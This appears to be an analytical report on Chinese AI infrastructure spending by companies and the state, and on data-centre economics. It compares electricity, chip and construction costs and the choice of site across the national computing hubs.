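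Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told Wang and Yang that he hoped for more Chinese-made chips in the second half of 2026, particularly for inference. Asked whether Tencent would design its own, he said that doing so would not solve the shortage of manufacturing capacity, and that none of the chipmakers he dealt with could meet demand. This suggests that Tencent could have bought few additional chips even with a larger budget. Other companies' spending plans may also be an unreliable guide to how much computing capacity they will add.

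ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may have the largest budget of the three, but the evidence for it is weaker. 虎嗅网's *AI进入“重工业时代”* (2026) puts its planned AI infrastructure spending at up to $70 billion in 2026 and perhaps $100 billion in 2027. ByteDance is privately owned and, unlike Alibaba, does not publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders can't easily check how much of this it has spent.

The upper figure for ByteDance is hard to reconcile with other estimates. At about 6.75 yuan to the dollar, $70 billion is 470 billion yuan, more than Alibaba originally planned to spend in three years. The economist Lu Ting estimates that AI capital expenditure in all of China will be about 500 billion yuan in 2026 on a narrow definition, or 1.2 trillion on a broad one that adds power grids and suppliers, according to 和讯网's *4万亿！一个国家级新基建投资周期正在开启* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent together are already spending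 at a rate of about 364 billion yuan a year, so another 470 billion from ByteDance would far exceed Lu's narrow estimate. Either ByteDance is spending well below its reported limit, or much of its spending is abroad, or Lu's narrow definition leaves out much of what these companies buy.

### The state's plans

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. According to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. At least 80% of the core technology would be Chinese, and the NDRC would link the country's scattered facilities by 2028. The money would come mainly from government debt, including special bonds with very long terms, and from state funds for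 strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest.

Bloomberg's sources said the plan was at an early stage and could change, and there is no public sign that the government has adopted it. On 30 July, however, the Communist Party's Politburo made the six infrastructure networks, including the computing network, an economic priority for the second half of 2026. The next day the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, cited an outside estimate that the computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in 2026–2030. He said companies would provide most of it. In June the NDRC had said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network.

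This sounds different from a programme funded mainly by government debt. Part of the difference may be in how spending is labelled, because China Mobile and China Telecom are companies too. If either builds a data centre with a loan from a state bank, officials can count it as corporate investment. The government may also have decided since June to rely more on private money, or the 4 trillion may cover more than the draft does.

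The National Data Administration said in May 2025 that it would use long-term special treasury bonds for data infrastructure, according to 和讯网. This funding does not depend on a formal announcement of the draft plan, so parts of the plan could go ahead without one. Anyone waiting for a single published plan could therefore miss much of the spending.

MIIT's five-year plan, which sets its target of 9,800 EFLOPS, projects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030. The plan also includes 50 base stations for 5G per 10,000 people and 320 million gigabit broadband subscribers, according to the Hangzhou government. Much of the money will probably go to telecom networks, so it would be wrong to treat the total as an AI budget.

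### How to compare the sums

These figures cover different periods and different things, although headlines put them side by side. The table converts them to yearly rates, using the same exchange rate of 6.75.

| Sum | Billion yuan a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's three-year plan | 127 | Announced in 2025 |
| Alibaba at its pace in April–September 2026 | 236 | Spent |
| Tencent, 2025 | 79 | Spent |
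| Tencent at its pace in January–March 2026 | 128 | Spent |
| ByteDance, 2026 | Up to 470 | Reported plan |
| NDRC draft | 400 | Apparently not adopted |
| Computing network, estimate cited by the NDRC | 800 | Estimate |
| MIIT plan, all information infrastructure | 760 | Official plan |
| American companies, 2026 | About 4,900 | Planned |

Announcements do not reliably predict what companies later spend. Alibaba is well ahead of its plan, while Tencent spent less than it planned in 2025. There is no record of spending yet for the state's plans, so the figures for Alibaba and Tencent deserve more weight than the larger figures below.

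The Chinese rows also can't be added together, because the same spending could appear in more than one. If China Mobile builds an AI data centre with money from special bonds, for example, the building could count towards the NDRC draft, the estimate of 4 trillion and MIIT's 3.8 trillion. The rows also differ in scope. The draft leaves out private spending by Alibaba and Tencent, but the 4 trillion probably includes it, since that money comes mainly from companies. The 4 trillion for the computing network alone is larger than MIIT's 3.8 trillion for all information infrastructure, so the two figures must be based on different definitions.

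The company figures are worldwide totals, so a server that Alibaba installs in Hong Kong or Singapore adds to its capital expenditure but not to the capacity that MIIT counts inside China. But when a Chinese company rents chips abroad, the fee usually counts as a running cost, so the company gains training capacity that its capital expenditure doesn't show.

Alibaba attributed part of its increase in spending to higher prices for chip components, a category that includes memory, but did not say how much. If those higher prices made its equipment 20% more expensive on average, the 75% rise in spending in the second quarter would have bought only 46% more equipment (1.75 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.46).

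Labour and construction are cheaper in China than in the United States, as The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* points out, so a yuan buys more walls, wiring and cooling than the exchange rate suggests. Cheap construction does not lower the price of Nvidia chips, though, so the saving matters more for power-hungry sites with older chips than for clusters of the newest ones.

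### American spending in 2026

American companies, led by Meta and Microsoft, planned to spend about $725 billion on AI in 2026. That is more than twice the NDRC draft's five-year total and about twelve times its annual average.

A fairer comparison uses the Chinese companies' spending. If Alibaba and Tencent spent at their recent rates and ByteDance spent its reported maximum, the three would spend about $124 billion. The American total is almost six times that, and nearly ten times Lu's narrow estimate of about $74 billion for all of China. The United States had roughly seven times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, so Chinese companies don't seem to be spending enough to close the gap unless they get far more capacity for their money.

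Alibaba's cash outflow is normal for the industry at the moment. Caijing's *拆解美国八家科技公司算力账本* (2026) found that cash from operations no longer covered capital expenditure at seven of eight large American builders of computing capacity. Microsoft was the exception, but it still sold $25 billion of bonds in October. Cloud companies and data-centre operators had raised more than $313 billion in 2026 through bonds with high credit ratings, about three times as much as in 2025.

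Lenders have had a reason to provide the money because six of the eight companies had about $2.6 trillion of signed orders that they had not yet fulfilled. But their share prices fell sharply in early November as investors worried that financing might not keep up with construction. If borrowing became much harder for American companies, the spending gap could narrow without any increase in Chinese spending. Chinese companies have more reason to worry about getting the chips.

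### What each kind of money buys for training

The cloud companies' spending probably contributes the most to training large models, because they decide how to divide their accelerators between their own developers and paying customers. In August 2026 Alibaba released a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, more than thirty times as many as the model China Mobile and its partners trained across several sites. Alibaba also rents capacity to carmakers, robotics companies, banks and biotechnology firms, which use much of it for inference. ByteDance's spending would help other Chinese developers only to the extent that it rented out the chips.

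Smaller developers have to rent capacity or raise money for their own. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, planned to put half the proceeds of its stock-market listing into AI infrastructure, according to 虎嗅网. Such companies would benefit from the telecom operators' data centres, which are open to paying customers. But even China Mobile's Harbin centre is too small for the largest training runs, so smaller developers would use these centres mainly to run and adapt models.

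Special government bonds with very long terms are a sensible way to pay for buildings, cables and grid connections, which last for decades. Accelerator chips lose most of their value within several years, so a government that bought them with thirty-year bonds would still be repaying the debt long after scrapping them. The draft plan still includes chips, but state funds and shorter bank loans would be a better way to pay for them.

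Whoever pays for computing capacity also gains some control over how it is used. The government can attach conditions to bonds and state funds, such as a minimum share of Chinese chips or a connection to the national network. It cannot attach such conditions to servers that Alibaba buys with its own cash or the proceeds of a share sale, so it has to rely on permits, electricity supply and regulation. As long as private companies own most of the clusters suited to large training runs, state funding will give Beijing more influence over ordinary AI services than over the most advanced models.

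## Working out what a data centre costs and how much cheap electricity matters

Cheap electricity is the main economic argument for building data centres in western China. The NDRC justified the hub programme by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs, according to ChinaTalk's *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*. But the article puts electricity at only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI site. Both figures can be right, because operating costs exclude the chips and the building.

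### How electricity can be both 70% and 5% of the cost

Aqib Zakaria calculated the 5% figure in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. The table shows his estimate for a Chinese site filled with Huawei accelerators.

| Item | Three-year cost ($ million) | Share of total | Share of running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei accelerators | 4,160 | 60% | |
| Construction | 2,400 | 35% | |
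| Electricity | 350 | 5% | 91% |
| Staff | 33 | 0.5% | 9% |

On Zakaria's numbers, electricity makes up a larger share of running costs than the NDRC said, but he left out maintenance, outside network connections and taxes. If those came to $117 million over three years, or about 1% of the accelerators' price each year, electricity's share would be 70%.

The official figure also has weaknesses. In *算电协同助力算力网建设* (2026), Tian and Liu of Economic Daily say that electricity reaches 70–80% of operating costs in "some projects", so that range is not an average. Dagong Credit cites a research institute's figure of 60–70%. Neither source defines operating costs, and a company that includes server depreciation will get a much lower share for electricity than one that doesn't.

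Zakaria's estimate of 5% for electricity's share of the cost is probably too low for a busy site. He charges the whole building to the first three years, although it will last much longer, and assumes that the site draws only 60% of its maximum power. If the site instead runs at full load, the chips last five years and the building lasts fifteen, electricity comes to about 17% of the yearly cost. Zakaria also leaves out interest and the ordinary servers that work alongside the accelerators, and including them would lower the share again. On his original assumptions, the share falls to about 2% with Nvidia H200s, which cost far more per megawatt than Huawei's chips.

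A more detailed American model gives a similar answer. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a large site with recent Nvidia chips at $8.5 million per megawatt of computing equipment, including the cost of capital. Its inputs for electricity (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and a 71% load) imply that electricity makes up about 7% of that cost.

### The cost of useful computing

To compare two sites, a planner has to divide the full yearly cost by the computing that customers or developers actually use:

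cost per unit = (chips and servers + building and cooling + network + electricity + staff) ÷ useful computing delivered

electricity = computing load × PUE × hours × price

The formula includes a yearly share of the price of each one-off purchase, so the planner has to guess how long the purchase will last. For training, the useful output is the number of operations performed on runs that someone wants. For inference, *Position* (2026), a paper by researchers mostly in Guangzhou and Hong Kong, proposes counting tokens of acceptable quality.

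Consider a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment at full load and a PUE of 1.2. Over a year it uses:

100,000 kW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.05 billion kWh

Some solar projects in western China sell power for 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, while the price in parts of the east reaches 0.43 yuan, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. A data centre that uses about 1.05 billion kilowatt-hours a year would pay about 200 million yuan at the lower price and 450 million at the higher one, a difference of 250 million.

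That saving is close to a best case. Some small solar projects receive 0.19 yuan for their output, but a data centre usually also pays for the grid and for power at night. The national average Zakaria gives for industrial users, 6 cents, is about 0.40 yuan. Each 0.1 yuan off the delivered price saves this site about 105 million yuan a year.

The next table compares the saving with the other costs. It uses Zakaria's prices for chips, construction and staff, scaled to the 100-megawatt example and converted at 6.75 yuan to the dollar. Construction in China costs about $6 million per megawatt of total site power, or 4.9 billion yuan for this example. Filling the site with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend accelerators, costs 7.8 billion yuan, while filling it with H200s costs 25.9 billion yuan. The chips last five years and the building fifteen.

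| Yearly cost (million yuan) | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the network between them | 1,560 | 5,180 |
| Building and cooling | 320 | 320 |
| Staff | 20 | 20 |
| Electricity at 0.43 yuan | 450 | 450 |
| Total | 2,350 | 5,970 |
| Saving at 0.19 yuan | 250 (11%) | 250 (4%) |

An 11% saving is well worth having if two sites are otherwise equal, but it is much smaller than the official 70% suggests. In Han's *压降Token成本 算电协同推动普惠AI发展* (2026), industry experts describe pairing computing with power supply as one of the core ways to make tokens cheaper, but on these figures the cheapest western electricity would cut the cost of running a model on new Huawei systems by at most about a tenth.

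The table omits the cost of connecting the data centre to the outside network, which can offset some of the electricity saving. New fibre costs $70,000–150,000 per mile, according to Zhang, Li and Wang in *Decarbonizing data centers through regional bits migration*. A dedicated 1,000-mile line would therefore cost roughly 470 million to 1 billion yuan, or two to four years of the electricity saving. Sharing an existing line is cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues say the current east–west network lacks the bandwidth for the hub programme.

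### Power-hungry chips

Huawei's systems use about 1.8 times as much electricity per operation as H200s, based on Zakaria's estimates of the speed each can sustain in training. The 100-megawatt site would deliver about 35 EFLOPS with Huawei's chips and 63 with H200s. To match the H200s, the Huawei site would need another 77 megawatts of equipment, which would add 350 million yuan to the yearly electricity bill at the eastern price and 155 million at the western price. Cheap power thus saves more money for users of Chinese chips, and since November 2025 the authorities have made it cheaper still for some of them by paying up to half of their electricity costs.

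A better chip can still save far more money than cheaper electricity. The table below adds Nvidia's GB200 at the price Zakaria gives for American buyers. American export controls keep this chip out of China.

| Chip and electricity price | Yearly cost per EFLOPS (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 at 0.43 yuan | 66 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 at 0.19 yuan | 59 |
| Nvidia H200 at 0.43 yuan | 95 |
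| Nvidia GB200 at 0.43 yuan | 42 |

With free electricity, the Huawei site would still cost about 54 million yuan per EFLOPS, far more than the GB200 site would at the full eastern electricity price.

The H200's poor result depends on an uncertain price. Zakaria assumes $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, but gives a range of $322,500 to $500,000. At the bottom of that range, the cost falls to about 73 million yuan per EFLOPS. His totals work out at about 24 PFLOPS per million dollars for the American site, 18 for the Huawei site and 14 for the H200 site, which contradicts his conclusion that H200s would give Chinese sites a similar amount of computing per dollar to American ones. H200s make more sense for a developer who needs the most computing capacity in one place, or who cannot get enough Huawei systems.

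### Old servers and short-lived chips

Electricity matters most once the owner has written off the servers. For the 100-megawatt site, the remaining cost is then about 790 million yuan a year. Electricity is 57% of that, and paying the western price for it cuts the total by almost a third. Older sites also tend to be less efficient. The average PUE in China was 1.48 in 2023, according to CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024), and at that level electricity's share rises to 62%.

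Cheap power also keeps old servers competitive for longer. An old server might use five times as much electricity per operation as a new Huawei system. At 0.43 yuan per kWh, its electricity alone would cost about 64 million yuan per EFLOPS a year, nearly as much as buying and running the new system. At 0.19 yuan, it would cost 28 million yuan, and the owner would have good reason to keep the old server running.

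A colocation company, which rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, has much the same costs as the owner of written-off machines. This may be where the official range of 60–70% comes from. It also fits a finding in McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* that energy explains much of the difference in these sites' costs between countries. But looking only at the colocation company's costs can mislead a local government. The company might save a third of its own costs by building where power is cheapest, while a tenant with new Huawei chips saves at most 11% of the combined cost and may prefer to stay near its engineers and customers.

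The lifespan of the chips affects the yearly cost of a new site more than the price of electricity does. If the Huawei systems last three years instead of five, the yearly cost rises by about 1,040 million yuan, four times the greatest possible electricity saving. That saving's share of the total then falls to 7%. Equipment life also has a large effect in Epoch AI's American model, where a one-gigawatt site costs $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

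### Half-empty halls and idle chips

Leaving racks empty raises the cost of computing much less than leaving chips idle. If the operator fills only half of the Huawei site, it buys half the chips and uses about half the electricity but still pays for the whole building, so each EFLOPS costs about 15% more. If it buys all the chips and customers use them half the time, the cost of useful computing rises by about 80%, even on the generous assumption that electricity use also halves.

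At full power draw, the best-case electricity saving at a western site with Huawei chips offsets a loss of about 11% of useful work, or 39 days a year. If an eastern site with the same chips would be busy 60% of the time, the western one has to be busy at least 54% of the time to match it. With H200s, the saving offsets a loss of only 4%, or about 15 days. An unreliable power supply could cause some of this lost work, and Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Struggle to Power AI Data Center Boom* (2025) lists power stability among the west's difficulties.

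The government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024) set a target of filling at least 60% of racks nationwide by the end of 2025. Some centres have fallen far short of that level. ChinaTalk cites a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily about a western centre that had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30% of its servers' capacity. The centre cost over 30 million yuan a year to run, and no plausible electricity price would have made up for so little use.

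Zhang and colleagues modelled a related case, in which companies move half the existing work out of eastern data centres, from Beijing to Inner Mongolia, from Shanghai to Sichuan and from Guangzhou to Guizhou. The moves saved 5–12.5% of the energy, but none paid for itself once the model included the cost of building duplicate data centres in the west. This was true even with local electricity subsidies, which halve the price in some places.

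This result is a strong argument against abandoning usable buildings in the east. It is less relevant to new AI capacity, which needs a new building wherever it is located. For a company choosing between two new sites, the fair comparison is between their yearly costs and expected use.

So cheap electricity can determine where to put old servers, and it can settle the choice between two new sites with Chinese chips if both will be equally busy. It is rarely the deciding factor for a cluster of expensive new Nvidia chips, or for an inference centre that would lose customers by moving.

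### When getting connected matters more than the price

Waiting for electricity can cost a data centre more than paying a higher price for it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data centre. In their model, a one-year delay cost $543 million, while doubling the electricity price cost $441 million. A 50% price rise cost $221 million, about as much as a delay of just under four months.

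Epoch AI's model does not cover China, but the gap between the western price of 0.19 yuan and the eastern price of 0.43 yuan is about 3.6 American cents, less than half the average price in the model. If Chinese sites earned similar revenue, a company would do better to pay the eastern price than to wait half a year for cheap western power. Chinese operators may earn less from slower chips, which would make waiting less costly.

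The loss is greatest when the chips have already arrived. In the 100-megawatt example, Huawei chips sitting in a warehouse lose about 130 million yuan in value every month, so a two-month delay costs as much as a year of the best-case electricity saving. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that developers usually take delivery of chips near the end of construction, which limits this loss. In China, a shortage of chips may be the more common problem. A company that cannot buy enough accelerators, like Tencent in 2025, gains little from an early grid connection.

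In some eastern cities, companies find it harder to get permission to use electricity than to pay for it. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2022) required district governments to count the energy use of new data-centre projects towards their own conservation targets. It also required each project to generate at least 200,000 yuan of revenue a year per kilowatt, including revenue from the businesses it supported. That is more than forty times what the site in the example would pay for electricity at 0.43 yuan. A company that could not meet the revenue requirement, or find a district willing to take on its energy use, had to build outside Shanghai, however much it was willing to pay for power.

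## Choosing a site: coastal cities, their outskirts or the western provinces

A company that cannot build in Shanghai may be able to build nearby. Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that the first half of a 5 billion yuan data centre has opened in Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang province that borders the city. Jiashan also belongs to one of the ten areas where national planners most want companies to build. These areas are part of the East Data, West Computing programme, which, despite its name, has always included land close to the largest eastern cities.

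### Eight hubs and ten clusters

In 2021, the NDRC and three other bodies named the eight hubs in *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*. A hub is a whole region, and a cluster is an area inside it for large data centres. The table lists the ten clusters and the capacity figures Hanso collected for the end of 2024.

| Hub | Clusters | Reported capacity (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 at 32 bits |
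| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta demonstration area, Wuhu | No figure |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau | Shaoguan | 50.6 |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 15 in Sichuan, 3 in Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 at 16 bits |

The 2021 plan divides computing work by how much delay it tolerates. It reserves sites inside cities for tasks that need a one-way delay of at most 10 milliseconds (ms), such as high-frequency trading and connected cars. Data centre clusters should normally stay within 20 ms, which suits video calls, remote medicine and AI inference. The four interior hubs should first take work that does not need a quick response, such as offline analysis and backups, from all over the country. The plan dates from more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and does not mention training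 AI models, although training does not need a quick response either.

In December 2023 guidance (NDRC No. 1779), the NDRC, the National Data Administration and three other bodies added a target for the hubs to take more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025 (Xinhua, *China accelerates building of national computing power network*, 2023). The government's 2024 plan for green data centres repeated the target and asked companies to place new large centres in hub clusters first.

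Officials do not seem to have published the result. They have published the hubs' share of all existing capacity, which 安 and 王 (2026), in *2026绿色算力（人工智能）大会*, put at over 80% for intelligent computing capacity. They gave it alongside the count of 42 ten-thousand-card clusters, which dates from the end of 2025, so the 80% probably does too. That is enough for a rough test. Suppose the hubs had held all of the 780 EFLOPS that the National Data Administration reported in August 2025. To hold 80% of the 1,590 EFLOPS in December, they would still have needed this share of the increase:

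(0.8 × 1,590 − 780) ÷ (1,590 − 780) ≈ 61%

The hubs must have held less than all the intelligent capacity in August, so their true share of the increase was higher. They therefore probably met the target for intelligent capacity, at least in those months. The target also covered general-purpose computing, which this test does not assess. Some of the increase may also reflect officials counting older sites for the first time.

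Meeting the 60% target did not require anyone to move west, because four of the hubs contain large cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu. An accelerator in Jiashan counts towards the target just as one in Gansu does.

### From the type of work to the network

A developer's choice of site depends first on whether the chips will be used for training or inference. Training can be done almost anywhere with reliable power, while the best location for inference depends on the service. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so its user will not notice another 30 ms. An AI agent that queries a company's database 300 times in a row would take nine seconds longer if each query were delayed by 30 ms, so it helps to keep the agent and the database close together.

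Distance alone adds less delay than many customers fear. According to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a signal's round trip through optical fibre takes about 0.01 ms per kilometre, and cables run about 1.2 times the straight-line distance. A site 1,500 kilometres away therefore adds about 18 ms. Switches and indirect routes add more.

| Route | Delay (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
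| Between major data centres in one city | 1 | National target |
| Jiashan to the Yangtze River Delta hub | 3 | Reported in 2025 |
| Shenzhen to Shaoguan | 3 | City target for 2025 |
| Shenzhen to Gui'an in Guizhou | 10 | City target for 2025 |
| Horinger in Inner Mongolia to Beijing | About 10 | Reported for 2023 |
| Yinchuan in Ningxia to seven national hubs | About 14 on average | Reported for 2024 |
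| Between national hubs, one way | Under 20 | Reported for 2022 |

The Jiashan figure comes from 张's *聚焦新质生产力系列之七:1ms城市算网,算力“高速公路”通车!*, and the figure for all the hubs comes from CAICT's *中国综合算力评价白皮书(2023年)* (2023). Only CAICT specifies that its figure is one-way delay, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Horinger is about 400 kilometres from Beijing, so by the fibre formula a signal should take 5 ms to travel there and back, but routing and equipment at least double that time.

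Even so, many eastern companies refuse to move their work west because of network delay, according to a trade newspaper under MIIT that ChinaTalk cites. The delays are too short to justify this for most training and much inference. Companies may have better reason to worry about the cost of sending large amounts of data. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes about 22 hours to send over a fully used line of 100 gigabits per second. At Qu and colleagues' figure of 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, this would use 60,000 kilowatt-hours, worth about 24,000 yuan at the average industrial price. That is trivial for a training set that moves once, though the company also has to rent the line. A business that uploads video from thousands of cameras all day would have to keep renting it.

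Chinese policy supports sites both inside and outside cities. The hub programme directs large sites out of the cities, but Lin (2025) reports in *Superfast Computing Planned for Urban AI* that MIIT is also guiding a plan for millisecond networks between urban data centres. These networks will make smaller urban sites more useful by letting customers combine several sites for inference.

### Climate, staff and power

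Building in a cool climate saves a modest amount of money on electricity. Zhangbei, a county in Zhangjiakou, has an average temperature of 2.6°C and can cool servers with outside air on more than 300 days a year, according to Li Donghong, Wang Qing and colleagues (2024) of Tsinghua University in *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告*. Its PUE was 1.2 in 2023, compared with 1.3 in Gui'an. At the 100-megawatt site in the cost example, that difference would save about 35 million yuan a year, or 1.5% of the total cost with Huawei chips.

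Water can matter more in the dry north. Data centres in Horinger used 1.65 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that their computing equipment consumed. At that rate, the 100-megawatt site would need about 1.4 million cubic metres a year. Before choosing a cooling system, a developer has to find out whether the local authorities will allow it to use that much.

Skilled technicians are harder to find inland. A 2021 industry survey cited by ChinaTalk found that 87.5% of data-centre staff were in North, East and South China. Chinese statistics usually count Inner Mongolia as part of North China, so the survey is stronger evidence of a shortage in Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia than in Inner Mongolia. Wages are under 1% of the yearly cost in the example, so a developer can afford to pay people extra to move. But repairs may take longer if specialists live far away, leaving expensive chips idle.

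Data centres in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, paid 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2023, partly because of subsidies. This was the lowest price the Tsinghua researchers found. Compared with paying 0.43 yuan in the east, it would save the example site about 116 million yuan a year, or 5% of its cost with Huawei chips and 2% with H200s. The site would save more than twice as much at the best-case price of 0.19 yuan.

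Local governments can offer permission to use power, which is more valuable than a discount. The 2021 plan promised to help projects in hub clusters with energy quotas, the limits that make building in Shanghai so difficult. Ulanqab, the city east of Hohhot, helps data centres that serve the whole country apply for separate quotas and gives them priority for land.

For a large training cluster with Chinese chips, Inner Mongolia looks like the best choice by most of these criteria. A company that serves banks or factories in Shanghai would usually do better in a place like Jiashan.

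### Has computing moved west?

In 2022, 80% of China's computing was in the east, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk argues that the programme has changed this less than its name suggests, and that most new capacity goes to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. The main evidence is a 2025 CAICT ranking of provinces, in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu came first, followed by Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong.

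Eight of those ten places, all except Shanxi and Shandong, lie in hub regions, so ChinaTalk's ranking is compatible with the official figure of over 80%. Neither shows how much capacity has gone west. The official figure combines eastern hubs such as Guangdong with western ones such as Gansu. The ranking orders the provinces without giving amounts, and it covers existing capacity, so it cannot show where the growth took place.

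Hanso's figures are the closest thing to a regional breakdown of computing capacity. By those figures, the four interior hubs had a combined capacity of about 187 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. If all of that were 16-bit capacity, it would equal 24% of the national total six months later. But the source mixes number formats, has no figure for the Yangtze River Delta, and gives exactly 50.6 EFLOPS for both Shaoguan and Horinger, which looks like a copying error. A quarter is therefore only a plausible guess for the interior's share.

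Provincial totals are also a poor guide to training capacity. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, now has more AI capacity than all of Jiangsu's data centres had at the end of 2025. Inner Mongolia could therefore run a much larger training job than Jiangsu, even though Jiangsu's total is higher. Totals can also overstate training capacity. The newspaper that ChinaTalk cites found in March 2026 that some western hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose computing, which is of little use for training large models.

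The west has gained at least one of China's most important training sites, but most computing has probably stayed in or near the eastern cities.

### Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Zhangjiakou

The Tsinghua researchers collected comparable figures for the main data-centre areas at the end of 2023. The share filled is the proportion of racks in use.

| | Gui'an (Guizhou) | Horinger (Hohhot) | Jining (Ulanqab) | Zhangbei (Zhangjiakou) |
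|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard racks | 153,000 | 177,000 | 38,000 | 79,000 |
| Share filled | 58% | 61% | 68% | 85% |
| All computing capacity (EFLOPS) | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| PUE | 1.3 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| Tenants include | Huawei, Tencent, Apple | State banks, Huawei, Tencent | Alibaba, Apple, Kuaishou | Alibaba |

Zhangbei had about half as many racks as Gui'an but three-quarters as many racks in use. It has close ties to Alibaba and takes computing work that no longer fits in Beijing. It officially belongs to an eastern hub, although its cold, windy plateau is far more like neighbouring Ulanqab than the suburbs of Beijing. Hohhot counts as part of the interior but is much closer to Beijing than Shanghai is.

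Early commitment from a large tenant seems to explain the difference better than closeness to a big city, though four or five places are too few to prove it. Zhongwei in Ningxia, over 1,000 kilometres from the coast, had filled 90% of its racks, with Amazon as an early customer.

Gui'an, in Guizhou province, has drawn large data centres despite being far from the coastal cities. It has mild summers and access to hydropower, and it attracted all three telecom operators as well as Huawei, which runs its largest data centre there, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026). Guizhou aimed to almost triple its computing capacity, from 55 EFLOPS in 2024 to 150 in 2025.

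Horinger has changed the most. In 2023 only 0.6 of its 2.6 EFLOPS was suited to AI or scientific supercomputing, and state banks used the area for backup centres. Three years later, Huawei's site alone had about thirty times the area's 2023 total. 安 and 王 report that Hohhot and Ulanqab signed 13 more projects in August 2026, worth a combined 136.1 billion yuan. Only part of that money would buy computing capacity, because the projects include chip testing and equipment factories as well as data centres. Signed agreements also often lead to less investment than announced.

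### Counties and partners outside the clusters

Smaller places are now competing for data centres too. Shatian, a coastal town in the Guangdong city of Dongguan, announced in July 2026 that it would spend 100 billion yuan by 2030 on a computing park on a barren island, according to Chen. That is more than a quarter of the amount in Alibaba's three-year plan for the whole company. Some experts told Chen they feared overbuilding, and such a large plan from a town deserves scepticism until the town names its customers.

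Shatian also tests how strictly Beijing will enforce its siting policy. It is in the Guangdong hub but far from Shaoguan, the hub's only cluster, where the 2024 plan would send large centres first. Jiashan's location fits the policy. If its figures are for 16-bit calculations, the 15 EFLOPS already open there are more than twice the capacity of China Mobile's cluster in Harbin, and the second half will bring the total to 30 EFLOPS. A site that size next to Shanghai could handle substantial training as well as inference.

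Chongqing, by contrast, is planning a joint cluster in Xinjiang, about 2,300 kilometres to the north-west. Under its June 2026 plan, two separate data routes will connect the cluster to the city, so that one broken cable does not cut it off. At that distance, fibre alone would add about 28 ms to a round trip. This delay is acceptable for training and for the "token factories" (centres that run models in bulk) that Chongqing wants there.

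Chongqing could schedule 30 EFLOPS of computing capacity in 2025 and aims for 50 in 2026. A draft plan from September 2025, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, set targets of 110 EFLOPS and completion of the Xinjiang project by 2027. The final version lowers the target to 100 EFLOPS and gives no completion date for the Xinjiang project, which suggests that officials expect the work to take longer.

Xinjiang was not in the original programme but has been building data centres anyway. Hanso writes that the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation with its own towns and companies, was responsible for 37 data centres there in 2025. Xinjiang's partnership with Chongqing makes regional statistics harder to interpret. If Chongqing counts machines in Xinjiang as capacity it can schedule, and Xinjiang counts them as its own, adding the two totals will count them twice.

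### Two models of where data centres should go

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the risk of putting too many data centres in one place. Their Power Stress Index divides the electricity a region's data centres use by what the region can generate. They expect that a region above 0.25 may need new transmission lines or extra plants for peak hours. They project nearly 0.5 for Ireland in 2030 and over 0.25 for Oregon, but less than 0.1 for Texas, which has a much larger and more varied power system.

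The evidence for the projections is weak. The researchers asked a language model to predict from company reports and news articles where six American companies would build, and gave more weight to places that the texts described positively. They included no Chinese companies, so the results don't apply directly to the ten clusters.

The index is still useful for Chinese planners. A site with one gigawatt of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.2 uses about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load. To keep the index below 0.1, the surrounding region would have to generate more than 105 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Inner Mongolia generates several times that, but the power lines around one cluster may not be able to deliver enough to the site. Putting most large centres into ten clusters makes this problem more likely, even in provinces with plenty of power.

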